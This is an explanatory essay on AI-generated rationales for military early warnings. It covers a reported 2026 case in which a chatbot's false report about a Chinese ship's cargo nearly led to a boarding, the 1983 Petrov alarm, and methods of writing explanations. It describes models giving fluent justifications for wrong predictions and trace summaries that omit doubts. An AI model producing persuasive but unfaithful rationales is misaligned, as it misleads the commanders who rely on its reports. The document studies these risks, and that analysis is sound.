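# Explaining AI early warnings to military commanders: justified trust or persuasion

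## What is an AI early warning, and why explain it to a commander?

An early warning is a message, received in time to act on it, that an attack or other hostile act may be under way or coming. Radar crews, satellite operators and intelligence analysts have produced such messages for decades. Software now does part of this work by detecting missiles in sensor data, finding vehicles in satellite images and estimating the chance that a crisis will turn into a war. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can add a few paragraphs that give reasons for the warning.

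A commander who receives those paragraphs has to decide whether to raise readiness, move forces or do nothing. The text is useful if it helps the commander believe true warnings and reject false ones. But it might make every warning more convincing, and then the commander would be better off without it whenever the warning is wrong.

### From sensor to commander

In an invented case, a satellite photographs bridging equipment on a railway siding near a border, an intercepted radio message mentions fuel deliveries, and people living nearby complain online about closed roads. In the United States these pieces come from different agencies. *The Defense Warning Network* (2013), the Department of Defense directive that sets out who warns whom, assigns intercepts to the National Security Agency, imagery to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and analysis that draws on all sources to the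 Defense Intelligence Agency. The people at this first step can check whether the sensor worked, whether the picture shows the right place on the right day, and whether the objects on the siding really are bridges. They may never see the other pieces, so they are poorly placed to judge what the pieces mean together.

An AI early-warning model combines data from several sources. According to Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, is looking for software that merges video, radar, satellite imagery and classified reports into alerts with confidence scores within five seconds of the data arriving. The alerts could go to an analyst, a human-supervised process, or an automated one. The requirements that Military Times lists include visual displays for frontline operators but no written reasons for the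 alerts.

Developers and testers can check how such a model performs on past cases, and they can remove one input to see whether the model still issues the alert. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), a joint report by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in Washington and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, suggests testing models by giving them only what analysts knew before Pearl Harbor or the September 11 attacks. It also warns that the more datasets and models developers combine, the harder it becomes to trace an output back to its assumptions. Testing on past cases measures a model's average performance, which is not enough to establish whether tonight's alert is right.

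That question falls to the analyst. Balakrishnan and colleagues want analysts to compare model outputs as data points, with humans still validating the information and knowing where it came from. An analyst can open the original photograph, ask for another satellite pass and look for an innocent explanation, such as a scheduled exercise or a flood that washed out a road bridge. The directive favors fully evaluating alternative hypotheses and presents the warning network as a way to bring forward minority opinions that ordinary analysis tends to discount. But the analyst can usually see only what the software displays about how the model weighed the photograph against the intercept.

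The commander receives the warning last. At the top of the American system, an intelligence watch in the National Joint Operations Intelligence Center warns the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff; regional commanders have their own intelligence staffs. A commander may know things that nobody further down knows, such as what allies said that morning or which of their own side's flights the adversary could be reacting to, but seldom has the time or access to go back to the photograph. A written rationale takes the place of checks that other people could have made but the commander cannot.

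### From years to minutes

How thoroughly a warning can be checked depends on its kind. Balakrishnan and colleagues sort models that try to predict geopolitical events into three families. Missile warning is a fourth, much faster kind.

| Kind of warning | Typical output | Time window | What there is time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political risk score | A number for each country, often shown as a heat map | Years | Nearly everything, including the model itself |
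| Forecast of an uncertain outcome | Who will win a scheduled election, and what follows | Weeks to months | The sources, rival forecasts, the forecaster's record |
| Location of events | Where troops are and where they may go next | Days to weeks | New images, a second source, some alternative explanations |
| Missile detection | A launch point and a track | Minutes | Another sensor, and little else |

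Slow warnings can be too obvious to be useful. Most policymakers would say they don't need a model to rate Denmark stable and Niger unstable two years out. Location models address questions that commanders ask, but they forecast only a short way ahead, often a week or less, and their users apply them to narrow areas such as Ukraine or the Taiwan Strait.

At the fast end of early warning, *The Pentagon's New China Report* (Erickson, 2025) summarizes American estimates that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and that an alert can reach a command center in three to four minutes. The estimates do not attribute the detection to AI, but they show how little time there would be to read a rationale. Someone with four minutes may manage two lines, while a page of argument suits a warning issued weeks ahead.

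### What exists, and how good it is

American missile warning is already semi-automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how software detects and tracks possible launches while human operators interpret the data and assess the threat. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Relying on press accounts, Balakrishnan and colleagues mention two American systems for earlier warning of ground attacks. One, from the company Rhombus Power, reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the other, the military's own Raven Sentry, reportedly predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan.

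Public evidence about China is more indirect. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025) uses patent applications, procurement records, military newspapers and contractors' claims. These sources indicate that the People's Liberation Army has designed intelligence tools around language models and has probably bought some, with early warning among the advertised functions. In December 2024, a state-owned research institute filed for a patent on a military language model that would learn from intercepts, imagery and agents' reports. Some Chinese military researchers are wary, and one group wrote that the limits of ChatGPT-like tools inside command systems could have catastrophic consequences. Haver notes that sellers have a strong incentive to exaggerate, and leaves open how much the army uses these tools.

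The evidence on AI forecasting has changed since April 2025, when the SCSP and CETaS report stated that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints with high accuracy. The report attributed this to scarce data, since wars and coups are rare, and to the difficulty of modeling what a few people will decide. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put several systems level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. On questions from prediction markets, which often call for judgment about one-off events, the leading system ranked above the superforecasters' median. The comparison is less direct than it looks, because the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024 and extrapolates from them. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats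 some of the best human forecasters* reported that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September, and that other AIs came second and fifth.

So the 2025 verdict looks out of date for questions that get a public answer within weeks or months. Governments have noticed, and the forecasting firm Mantic has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. It is less clear how far the skill carries over to military warning. Both rankings pool questions on many subjects, including oil prices and disease outbreaks, so a good overall score is weak evidence of skill at predicting surprise attacks, which an adversary works hard to hide. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* adds that about a year earlier AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, and that experts still expect the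 best humans to be ahead on them. Commanders ask conditional questions all the time, such as whether an adversary will fire if they move their ships.

### Detecting activity and interpreting intent

In May 2024, shortly after Taiwan's President Lai Ching-te took office, China held a military exercise around the island called Joint Sword-2024A. Taiwan could report the ships and aircraft, but their movements were consistent with a political signal, a show of coercion, a deterrent message or preparation for war. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, uses the episode to distinguish detection, which machines can do in seconds, from interpretation, which takes context, consultation and time. The commentary is an argument, not a study, but others make the same distinction from the technical side. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*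 (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) accepts predictions of where a ballistic missile will land, because they rest on well-understood physics and directly applicable data, but asks for additional scrutiny of predictions about what people will do.

The gap matters because commanders often act before they understand what a warning means. A commander who is unsure what an exercise means may still raise readiness, since doing nothing feels riskier. The other side sees this and responds, and the commander's sensors then detect the response. RSIS describes two episodes in which leaders had to work out what a warning meant. In 1983, Soviet systems indicated a possible missile attack, and in 1995, Russia detected a rocket launched from Norway. Neither warning set off a counterattack. Modern AI played no part in either episode, so they show only that detecting something does not establish what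 it means, and that time to reassess can be very valuable.

The same distinction determines how much a warning depends on its written rationale. A second sensor can confirm or rule out a warning that a missile has left its silo, but no sensor can quickly settle whether an exercise is cover for an invasion, so the case for that warning rests largely on argument.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested several language models on eleven moments in the opening days of the 2026 war with Iran. The models received only the news published before each moment and were asked what would happen next. On February 27, the day before the American and Israeli strikes, they broadly agreed that the American build-up pointed toward military action, but disagreed about whether Washington might put sanctions or diplomacy first. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave heavy weight to reports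 of progress at talks in Geneva and treated the build-up as leverage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated diplomacy much less likely, arguing that so large a deployment had created its own momentum. Both readings came with fluent, well-organized reasons drawn from the same articles, and a commander could not have told from the prose which would prove correct. Overall, the models did better on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics. Because all eleven moments came from a war that did break out, the study cannot show how often the same models would have predicted war from a build-up that ended in a deal.

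### Warnings that nobody believes

The older literature on surprise attack suggests that a warning sometimes has to persuade. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argued that the leaders who received the analysis most often made the crucial mistakes behind intelligence failures, and that the people who gathered the raw information seldom did. Cynthia Grabo, who spent decades as a warning analyst in the US government, wrote in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that a warning does not exist until the analyst has conveyed it and the leader knows that it is a warning.

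That view persists in current American thinking. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, drew seven principles from the literature and from practitioners. One is that warning "seeks to persuade decisionmakers". Another is that warning needs a distinct mindset, focused more on what is possible than on what is probable. This makes persuasion harder, because the analyst is asking a busy commander to take seriously something that will probably not happen.

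People want rationales from AI systems in large part because a bare score of 0.7 is easy to ignore. The Hindustan Times article lists the ability to explain reasoning as a strength of AI forecasters because it helps persuade decision-makers. Rationales also matter for accountability. Balakrishnan and colleagues credit today's mostly human process with easily explained assessments and a clear line of responsibility, both of which an unexplained machine alert puts at risk.

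Betts also recognized that a more sensitive warning system misses fewer attacks but raises more false alarms, and that after enough false alarms leaders stop reacting. Persuasion that works equally well for true and false warnings would use up the attention that leaders need to give the true ones.

### Terms for judging a rationale

A *rationale* is the written text that gives reasons for a warning, whether a person or a machine wrote it. It is *faithful* to the extent that it reports what produced the output, and *plausible* to the extent that readers find it convincing.

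An explanation can be plausible, true or faithful to how the model reached its answer without being all three. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two models from 2024 whether deaths in a conflict would rise sharply over the next 30 days, giving them only a country's name and the dates. For the seven countries with the thinnest English-language coverage relative to the fighting, Llama 3.3 answered yes in all 210 cases. This result doesn't show what current models can do, and the prompt gave the models little to reason from. But suppose somebody had asked Llama to justify one of those answers and received a paragraph about militias massing outside the capital. An officer might find the paragraph plausible, and it might even turn out to be true, but it would not be faithful, because the prompt didn't mention militias and the answer was yes every time. A rationale can also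 be faithful but wrong about the world. It may accurately report that the alert was based on a column of tanks when the tanks are inflatable decoys.

*Trust* is an attitude, the belief that a system's output will be correct. *Reliance* means acting on that output. An officer with three minutes left may follow a system they distrust, and another may praise a system but double-check everything it produces, so a survey about trust does not measure reliance. Trust is *justified* when it is based on the system's actual reliability in the case at hand, and rises and falls with it. *Overreliance* means accepting a wrong output.

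*Discrimination* is the ability to accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. A commander needs it more than a general readiness to believe warnings, because attacks are rare and even a good system may raise more false alarms than true ones. If a rationale convinces a doubtful commander that a real attack is under way, that counts in its favor only if a rationale for a false alarm would not have convinced the same commander.

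## Has an AI-written rationale ever misled a military command?

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report written with the help of AI apparently convinced American officers that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. They prepared to board the ship. This account comes from a CNN story based on anonymous sources, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). It is probably the closest public example of an AI-written warning misleading a command, but the text of the warning is secret, so outsiders can't tell how much reasoning it contained.

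### From a manifest to a boarding party

The episode began when an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. According to Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026), which seems to follow CNN's wording closely, the chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

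Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot and that it was wrong about the cargo, so they called off the operation.

All four of CNN's sources described plans to intercept the ship, but only two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. Two said military aircraft were already in the air, and only one of those two also described the boarding preparations. Report.az attributes the most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war", to a single source. "Almost started a war" is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* offers a more cautious guess, that a boarding would have caused a significant diplomatic incident.

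Repetition by other outlets does not make the story better supported, because their accounts of the incident all go back to CNN. Some outlets also changed the story. In the headline of TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, the ship carried nuclear arms, whereas the false report described components.

### What is still unknown

Nobody has publicly identified the chatbot. CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial or government product, and a former senior official told the network that the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* points to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform whose advertised uses include formatting documents, but says it isn't clear whether the analyst used it. Without knowing the model, it's hard to say whether the best systems of late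 2026 would make the same mistake.

According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), the ship's real cargo and destination are also unknown. The seriousness of the chatbot's error depends on what the cargo was. Many industrial goods, such as vacuum pumps and high-strength metals, have both civilian and nuclear uses. Mistaking one of these for a weapons component is an error a tired specialist might make, but reporting nuclear parts in a shipment of furniture would be much worse.

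Accounts differ on whether the chatbot or the analyst combined the secret and public material. In most of them the chatbot did, but in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst fed it a mixture of both. An analyst who had picked out the intercepts would have seen them and could have checked the answer against them. If the chatbot found them by itself, the analyst may never have read the evidence for the claim.

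Even less is known about the checks. TechRadar notes that nobody has said how the report was checked before it reached the operation's planners, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error. It is also unclear whether officials, when they finally looked into it, reread the manifest, questioned the analyst, consulted someone who knew the material or did something else.

The Pentagon responded to the story without confirming or denying it. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions, and Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* reported that neither had issued a statement. But an unnamed Defense Department official replied to two other outlets. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* and Infobae's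 *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia tras artículo de plan militar* (2026) carry essentially the same reply, in which the official said that the military assesses hundreds of potential threats a day, does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged plans, and remains committed to rigorous verification.

Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for investigations by inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs. Their letter relies on press reports and refers only to a "potential" AI hallucination, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, so it does not corroborate the story. An inspector general with access to the report, the chat log and the distribution list could answer most of the open questions.

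### The effect of a standard format

The analyst's second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first, because it produced a document that looked like any other intelligence report, the kind that, according to Report.az, military officials trust. The first use had produced an answer in a chat window. Anyone looking at that window would have known that the answer came from a chatbot, and could have read the question that prompted it or asked the chatbot which line of the manifest it was relying on.

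Readers have a sensible reason to trust a report that looks official. Somebody used to have to read the sources, decide how far to rely on them and write up the result, often with a colleague checking the draft. The format was therefore reasonable evidence that people had done this work. A chatbot can produce the same headings and sober prose in seconds, whether or not anybody has done it. Business Today's *Ghosts in the machine* describes this as laundering, because the analyst unintentionally passed made-up data through a second tool that made it look official.

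The order of events fits this explanation. Officials learned that AI was involved only after investigating, so either the report did not disclose it or nobody noticed the disclosure. Until then, commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive. Business Today writes that they authorized the interception because they trusted the report's official formatting, but it quotes nobody for this. A claim about nuclear components during a war over Iran's nuclear ambitions would have alarmed people in an email too. But if the email had said that the claim came from a chatbot, somebody would probably have opened the manifest sooner.

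Combining sources can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a manifest lists vacuum pumps and an intercept mentions that the buyer once worked with a research institute, but neither document mentions nuclear weapons. If a chatbot connects them and a report then states that open and classified sources indicate nuclear components, the reader will reasonably think that two sources agree, when the nuclear link is only the chatbot's unchecked inference from two harmless facts. Nobody outside the government knows whether the Chinese ship report went wrong like this, but the reported mix of sources would have allowed it.

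### Could it have happened without AI?

One view is that this was an ordinary failure of checking. The analyst should have compared the chatbot's answer with the manifest, and somebody should have asked for the evidence before aircraft took off. The Maritime Executive notes that companies using AI hold the person who delivers the work responsible for it. Many of the problems CNN's sources complained about were also human. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* lists the lack of a single standard for verifying AI output, pressure on analysts to work faster, and younger analysts who trust the tools too readily.

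In the summer of 1993, American officials said that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces tracked the ship for weeks. When inspectors searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam, with American experts present, they found none of the chemicals. No chatbot was involved, but the incident resembles the 2026 case, which also involved a Chinese ship, a wrong claim about its cargo and a confrontation in the Middle East.

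The war with Iran produced another example. After an American missile hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, critics suspected AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. The Decoder's later article, *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two central failures: a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not share data. Business Today, citing Bloomberg, adds that the analyst had flagged the building as a school years earlier in a tool with no link to the main target database. The role of AI in the strike remains disputed, but the missed note would have been fatal with or without it, because the people choosing targets received a finished entry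 that lacked the fact that should have removed the building from the list.

The 2026 error could have happened without AI, but AI may still have made a difference. One of CNN's sources said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". In 1993, people had to collect, interpret and vouch for the information behind the Yinhe claim, and any of them might have objected. In 2026, as far as the public account goes, one analyst with a chatbot could interpret the information and write it up alone, which left fewer occasions for a second person to see the evidence.

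AI may also weaken the checking that this view relies on. Defense One (2026) describes January research from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School in which people using language models spent less and less time examining the results and sometimes followed the model even when they knew it was wrong. The participants were not necessarily analysts, and the finding cannot explain what this analyst did. But it makes "a human should have checked" a weaker defense of the technology, since using the technology may lead people to check less.

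A comparison of error rates would settle the matter. If reports written with AI were wrong no more often than other reports, and officials caught their errors just as early, the Chinese ship would be a familiar kind of accident that happened to involve a new tool. No such figures are public. One source told CNN that AI hallucinations had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community, but did not say how many. AI use is widespread. TechRadar cites a Pentagon figure of more than 1.3 million personnel on GenAI.mil within five months.

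The check that did work depended on officials having time to look at the evidence, which they had because a cargo ship moves slowly and boarding one takes preparation. A missile warning would have left them only minutes and no chance to look at the evidence.

### Petrov's alarm in 1983

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker outside Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more, and rated the reliability of the information as the highest possible, but gave no reasons. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had apparently registered as the flare of rocket engines.

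In interviews with the Washington Post in 1999 and the BBC in 2013, Petrov explained why he had doubted the computer:

- Five missiles were too few. Petrov had learned to expect an American first strike to be massive, since a handful of missiles would do limited damage and invite retaliation.
- The satellite system was new, and he thought of it as still raw.
- The alarm had passed through almost thirty levels of checks, and he doubted that a real detection could have cleared them all so quickly.
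- Operators looking at the satellites' visual images saw no missiles, and ground radar did not pick any up either. The radar evidence was weak at first, because radar can't see missiles until they rise above the horizon.

He also thought that his civilian education had helped, because his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders.

Petrov drew these reasons from his knowledge of American strategy and of his own equipment, not from the alarm. In 2026, by contrast, the commanders received a finished report that already included an interpretation. A written rationale could have made Petrov's decision harder. For example, he might have read that five missiles were just what one would expect from a strike on the Soviet leadership, with the main attack to follow. That would have been a plausible answer to his best objection, but good writing would not have made it any more likely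 to be true.

A different rationale might have helped Petrov. If the computer had reported that the alarm was based on bright flashes near sunlit clouds, and that no other sensor had confirmed them, he would have had better grounds for doubt than a feeling that five missiles were too few for a real attack. The contrast between the two cases therefore doesn't show that commanders are better off when an alarm comes without an explanation.

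Petrov's success also does not prove that his judgment was good. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at about fifty-fifty. He could not order a launch himself, so it is uncertain what would have happened if he had reported the warning as genuine. The same kind of reasoning failed badly on the morning of December 7, 1941, when two radar operators in Hawaii reported a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer who took the call, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, knew that American bombers were due from California and told the operators not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, on their way to Pearl Harbor. Like Petrov, Tyler received a sensor report with no rationale and had a sensible reason of his own to discount it.

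Correctly rejecting one nuclear missile alarm, even bravely, is very weak evidence that an officer could have recognized a real attack. No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack, so an officer who had rejected every such alarm without looking at the screen would have been right every time.

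## How is the written rationale for a warning produced?

Petrov's computer gave him a warning without reasons. Developers can now add reasons to a warning in at least five ways, which differ mainly in the information available to the software that writes them. For example, a template draws on sensor readings, while a language model that writes a justification afterwards may have little more than the question and the answer.

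The American military wanted explanations from AI before chatbots existed. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a Pentagon research agency, ran the Explainable AI program to help users understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems. Many systems of that period performed well but produced no words, so researchers often explained them with heat maps or lists of influential inputs. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that language models, by contrast, readily supply a fluent explanation for any answer, with no guarantee that the answer or the explanation is right.

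An invented warning shows how the five methods differ. At 02:10 a radar satellite detects 38 trucks near a border crossing, where there are usually six at that hour. From the number of trucks and the hour, a warning model estimates a 62 percent chance of an attack within three days. A week earlier, a local newspaper announced that an army exercise would start nearby on Monday, but the model has no access to newspapers. In the sample texts below, "traceable" marks a statement that a reader could trace to one of these facts, and "untraceable" marks one that the facts don't support, though it may still be true.

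### Templates filled from sensor data

*SPLAIN* (Kazakova, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) describes a text generator, funded by American intelligence agencies, for warnings of cyberattacks. Sensors count, score, flag or filter files, tweets and websites. Warning generators turn the results into separate warnings, and a fusion module combines the related ones. ID tags connect these stages, so SPLAIN can trace a combined warning back to the sensor and the original tweet. It then copies the values into sentences with a fixed structure.

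In the sample output, a sensor that measures outrage reports an average of 70.91 percent toward "target X". Expanding the warning shows the two tweets behind that number, one calling some new policies "pure insanity" and the other calling a change "an attack on my wallet". The reader can recompute the average from the tweets' scores and see that the second tweet is about money, not hacking. Letting readers see weak evidence like this is valuable, but the sample doesn't explain why angry tweets should come before a cyberattack. Kazakova and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning does not always offer a direct causal link between input and output, so some explanations can only describe the model and its training data in general terms.

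For the border warning, a template might produce this:

> The vehicle counter recorded 38 trucks near the crossing at 02:10 (traceable). The usual number at this hour is 6 (traceable). The warning model estimates a 62 percent chance of an attack within three days (traceable).

The template can't introduce invented details, but it will repeat a sensor's miscount. It omits the exercise because that was reported in the newspaper, which the sensors don't cover. It also omits how 38 trucks led to a figure of 62 percent, which a doubtful commander would most want to question. A reader can open the image and count the trucks but can't check the percentage.

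### Feature scores turned into prose

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a popular way to fill that gap. It divides a model's output among its inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the border model's average output is 2 percent. Its estimate would be 42 percent with only the number of trucks and 12 percent with only the hour. With both, it is 62 percent. The number of trucks therefore adds 40 points if it is included first and 50 if it is included after the hour, so its SHAP score is the average, 45. The hour adds 10 or 20 points, so its score is 15. The two scores add up to 60 points, the difference between the average output and this one.

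With more inputs, the score is an average over every order in which the inputs could be given to the model. The software fills in the inputs not yet given, usually with values from past cases, so the choice of past cases affects the scores. A SHAP score also describes only the model. The 45 points show that the trucks raised the model's estimate, but not whether trucks at that crossing are a good sign of an attack.

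*Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to turn such scores into sentences. The prompt lists the most influential inputs, each with its name, value and SHAP score, and includes a line on what the model predicts. In an example about house prices, GPT-4o turns a living area of 2,090 square feet with a score of 16,382.07 into a statement that the living space raises the predicted price by about $16,400. GPT-4o has no access to the house or the inside of the pricing model. Anyone who has the list can check every number in the text.

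Other researchers want explanations that do more than restate numbers. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes descriptions, which put the scores into prose, from narratives, which arrange them into a story with causes and effects. SHAP scores don't contain that story, so the language model has to supply it.

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) presents XAIstories, a system that prompts GPT-4 for a "plausible, fluent story" about why a model could have made its prediction. The prompt limits the story to eight sentences and requires a summary at the end, partly because both can make a narrative more persuasive. It also tells GPT-4 whether the prediction was correct, which nobody could do for a live warning.

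In one of the published stories, a rejected loan applicant lives in his own house, but the table in the prompt lists him as renting. A reader with the table could catch that mistake. Another example is closer to early warning and harder to check. An image classifier mistook a lighthouse for a missile, and its answer changed when software blurred a cloud in the picture. Given this result and a written description of the image, GPT-4 suggested that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. That is a reasonable guess, but the test showed only that the cloud affected the classifier's answer.

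The border warning could acquire a story in the same way:

> The 38 trucks raised the estimate by 45 points (traceable), and the late hour raised it by 15 (traceable). Movement at night suggests that the column is trying to avoid detection (untraceable).

The last sentence reads most like intelligence analysis but has the least support. The exercise is still missing from the rationale because the model never received it as an input, so it has no SHAP score.

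### Answers that cite sources

A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages related to a question, puts them into the prompt and tells the language model to answer from them, with citations. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch, 2026) describes one for Brazilian Air Force image analysts that works without an internet connection. It finds the 20 passages closest to the question, ranks them again with a second model and passes at most five to the language model. Each passage keeps its document title and page number, so an analyst can read the original in the manual.

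The system's main model took 20.3 minutes to complete a ten-question test when it had to justify each answer in two to four lines, and 7.1 minutes when it gave only a letter. It got eight questions right either way. The tests ran on a graphics chip made for laptops. Better hardware would shorten both times, and speed matters most for missile warnings. A smaller model got five questions right with justifications and seven without, perhaps because an early mistake in the justification led it to a wrong answer. Ten questions are too few to show that, and the researchers also changed a randomness setting between the two runs. The four analysts in the study worked without the system, so it is not yet known whether it would help them.

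For the border warning, retrieval can bring in the exercise:

> A local newspaper announced an army exercise near the crossing, starting on Monday (traceable, article cited). The column is larger than the exercise requires (untraceable, same article cited).

If the article doesn't give the size of the exercise, the second sentence has no support. A reader who sees two citations without opening the article will probably still think both sentences are equally sound.

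*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi et al., 2026) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download, on questions about 415 public reports on geopolitics and security, and mistakes of this kind were common. Each model received the right passages, so the mistakes did not come from the search. The best model's answers were flawed for 28 percent of factual questions, 47 percent of questions that required an inference, and 70 percent of questions about risk. These figures include minor flaws, and the 70 percent probably comes from about a dozen answers because the benchmark has so few risk questions. The best model, Llama 3.3, also dates from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 would presumably do better. The higher rates for inference and risk are still a concern for early warning, which consists largely of inferences about risk.

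The search can also miss relevant passages. On average, the top ten results of a standard keyword search included 78 percent of the passages cited in the reference answers for risk questions, compared with 89 percent for factual questions. If the search missed the newspaper notice, the border rationale would omit the exercise, and the reader would have no sign that anything was missing.

A citation can be correct even when the model did not use the source, because the model may recall an answer from its training and attach a document that happens to agree. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) found that, in one small model, adding a citation depended heavily on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document.

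Some developers have the language model label each statement with its origin. In *Minos* (2026), a system for investigating cyberattacks, the model has to mark whether a claim comes from a threat report, a standard catalog of attack techniques or its own knowledge. A simple program then compares the labels with the sources and flags claims that don't match. This exposes invented sources, but it would not catch the sentence about the size of the column, because the cited article exists.

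### Reasoning traces and their summaries

Many language models generate a long text, the reasoning trace, before they answer. With this method the language model makes the judgment itself, so the trace can draw on everything in the prompt as well as anything the model learned in training. If the border prompt included the newspaper notice, part of the trace might read:

> There were 38 trucks at 02:10; there are usually 6 (traceable). An exercise starts on Monday (traceable), so this could be routine. But armies have used exercises to hide attacks (untraceable). An attack is more likely.

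The remark about hidden attacks is general knowledge, and a commander might agree with it. But it can't be traced to the data, because nothing there indicates that this exercise is a cover.

Users of commercial systems seldom see the reasoning trace itself. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appears to be a summary. To imitate these summaries, the researchers took traces from DeepSeek R1, which reveals them, and had GPT-4o-mini condense each to fewer than 250 words. They told it to highlight key events and outcomes, but their instructions did not mention doubts or rejected alternatives.

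The published example, a calculus problem, shows what a summary can lose. In the trace, the model stops several times to check whether a mathematical shortcut is valid, but the summary omits these checks. The trace also correctly describes the limits of the integral as symmetric, while the summary wrongly describes the function being integrated as symmetric. The final answer is still right, so a reader who checked only the answer would miss the error. The companies' own summaries may be more faithful to the trace than GPT-4o-mini's.

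A summary of the border trace could be very short:

> The size of the column and the hour of its movement (traceable) point to preparations for an attack (untraceable).

The summary omits the exercise, although it came up in the trace. A commander who has only the summary can check the trucks and the hour, but cannot tell that there was ever an innocent explanation to consider. Access to the full trace would solve that problem, but a trace can run to many pages, and tests of faithfulness have found that it may not show what actually produced the answer.

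### Explanations written after the answer

A post-hoc explanation starts from an answer that is already fixed. Palod and colleagues gave a second model, DeepSeek V3, only a problem and R1's answer, not R1's trace, and told it to explain why the answer was correct. V3 got the same instruction when R1 was wrong, so it had to argue for wrong answers too.

The same model can also make the prediction and write the rationale. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, a study led by the US Army Research Laboratory, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to predict whether students would pass a course and whether people earned above a certain income. The prompt told the model to give its prediction first and then explain it. The researchers varied only the last instruction, which asked for a neutral, a persuasive or an extremely persuasive explanation.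 Under all three instructions, 56 of 58 income predictions and 55 of 58 student predictions were the same, so the researchers could make the text more forceful without changing the evidence. GPT-4o was wrong about nearly a third of the students, so many of the explanations argued for a wrong prediction.

For the border warning, a one-sided explanation might read:

> A column of 38 trucks at 02:10 (traceable) is typical of a force moving to its starting positions under cover of darkness (untraceable).

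If the model had judged the movement harmless, the same instruction could have produced an equally confident paragraph about Monday's exercise. A reader can check the number of trucks, but the text doesn't show how strong the case was that the movement was harmless.

Palod and colleagues also tried two-sided explanations, for which the prompt asks why the answer might be correct and why it might be incorrect. Applied to the border, this could give:

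> The column is more than six times the usual size (traceable), which supports the warning. But an exercise starts nearby on Monday (traceable), and armies often drive at night to avoid traffic (untraceable).

This version gives the commander something to investigate, such as whether the trucks belong to the units that are due to take part. But the format requires objections even when there are no good ones. R1's answer to the calculus problem was correct, and the reasons against it were mostly mistakes that someone could have made, such as getting a sign wrong. A two-sided prompt about a true warning may likewise produce doubts that sound serious but have no basis.

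### Grading the text

Developers need to compare rationales, and testing them on people is slow, so they often grade the text alone. Explingo uses four grades:

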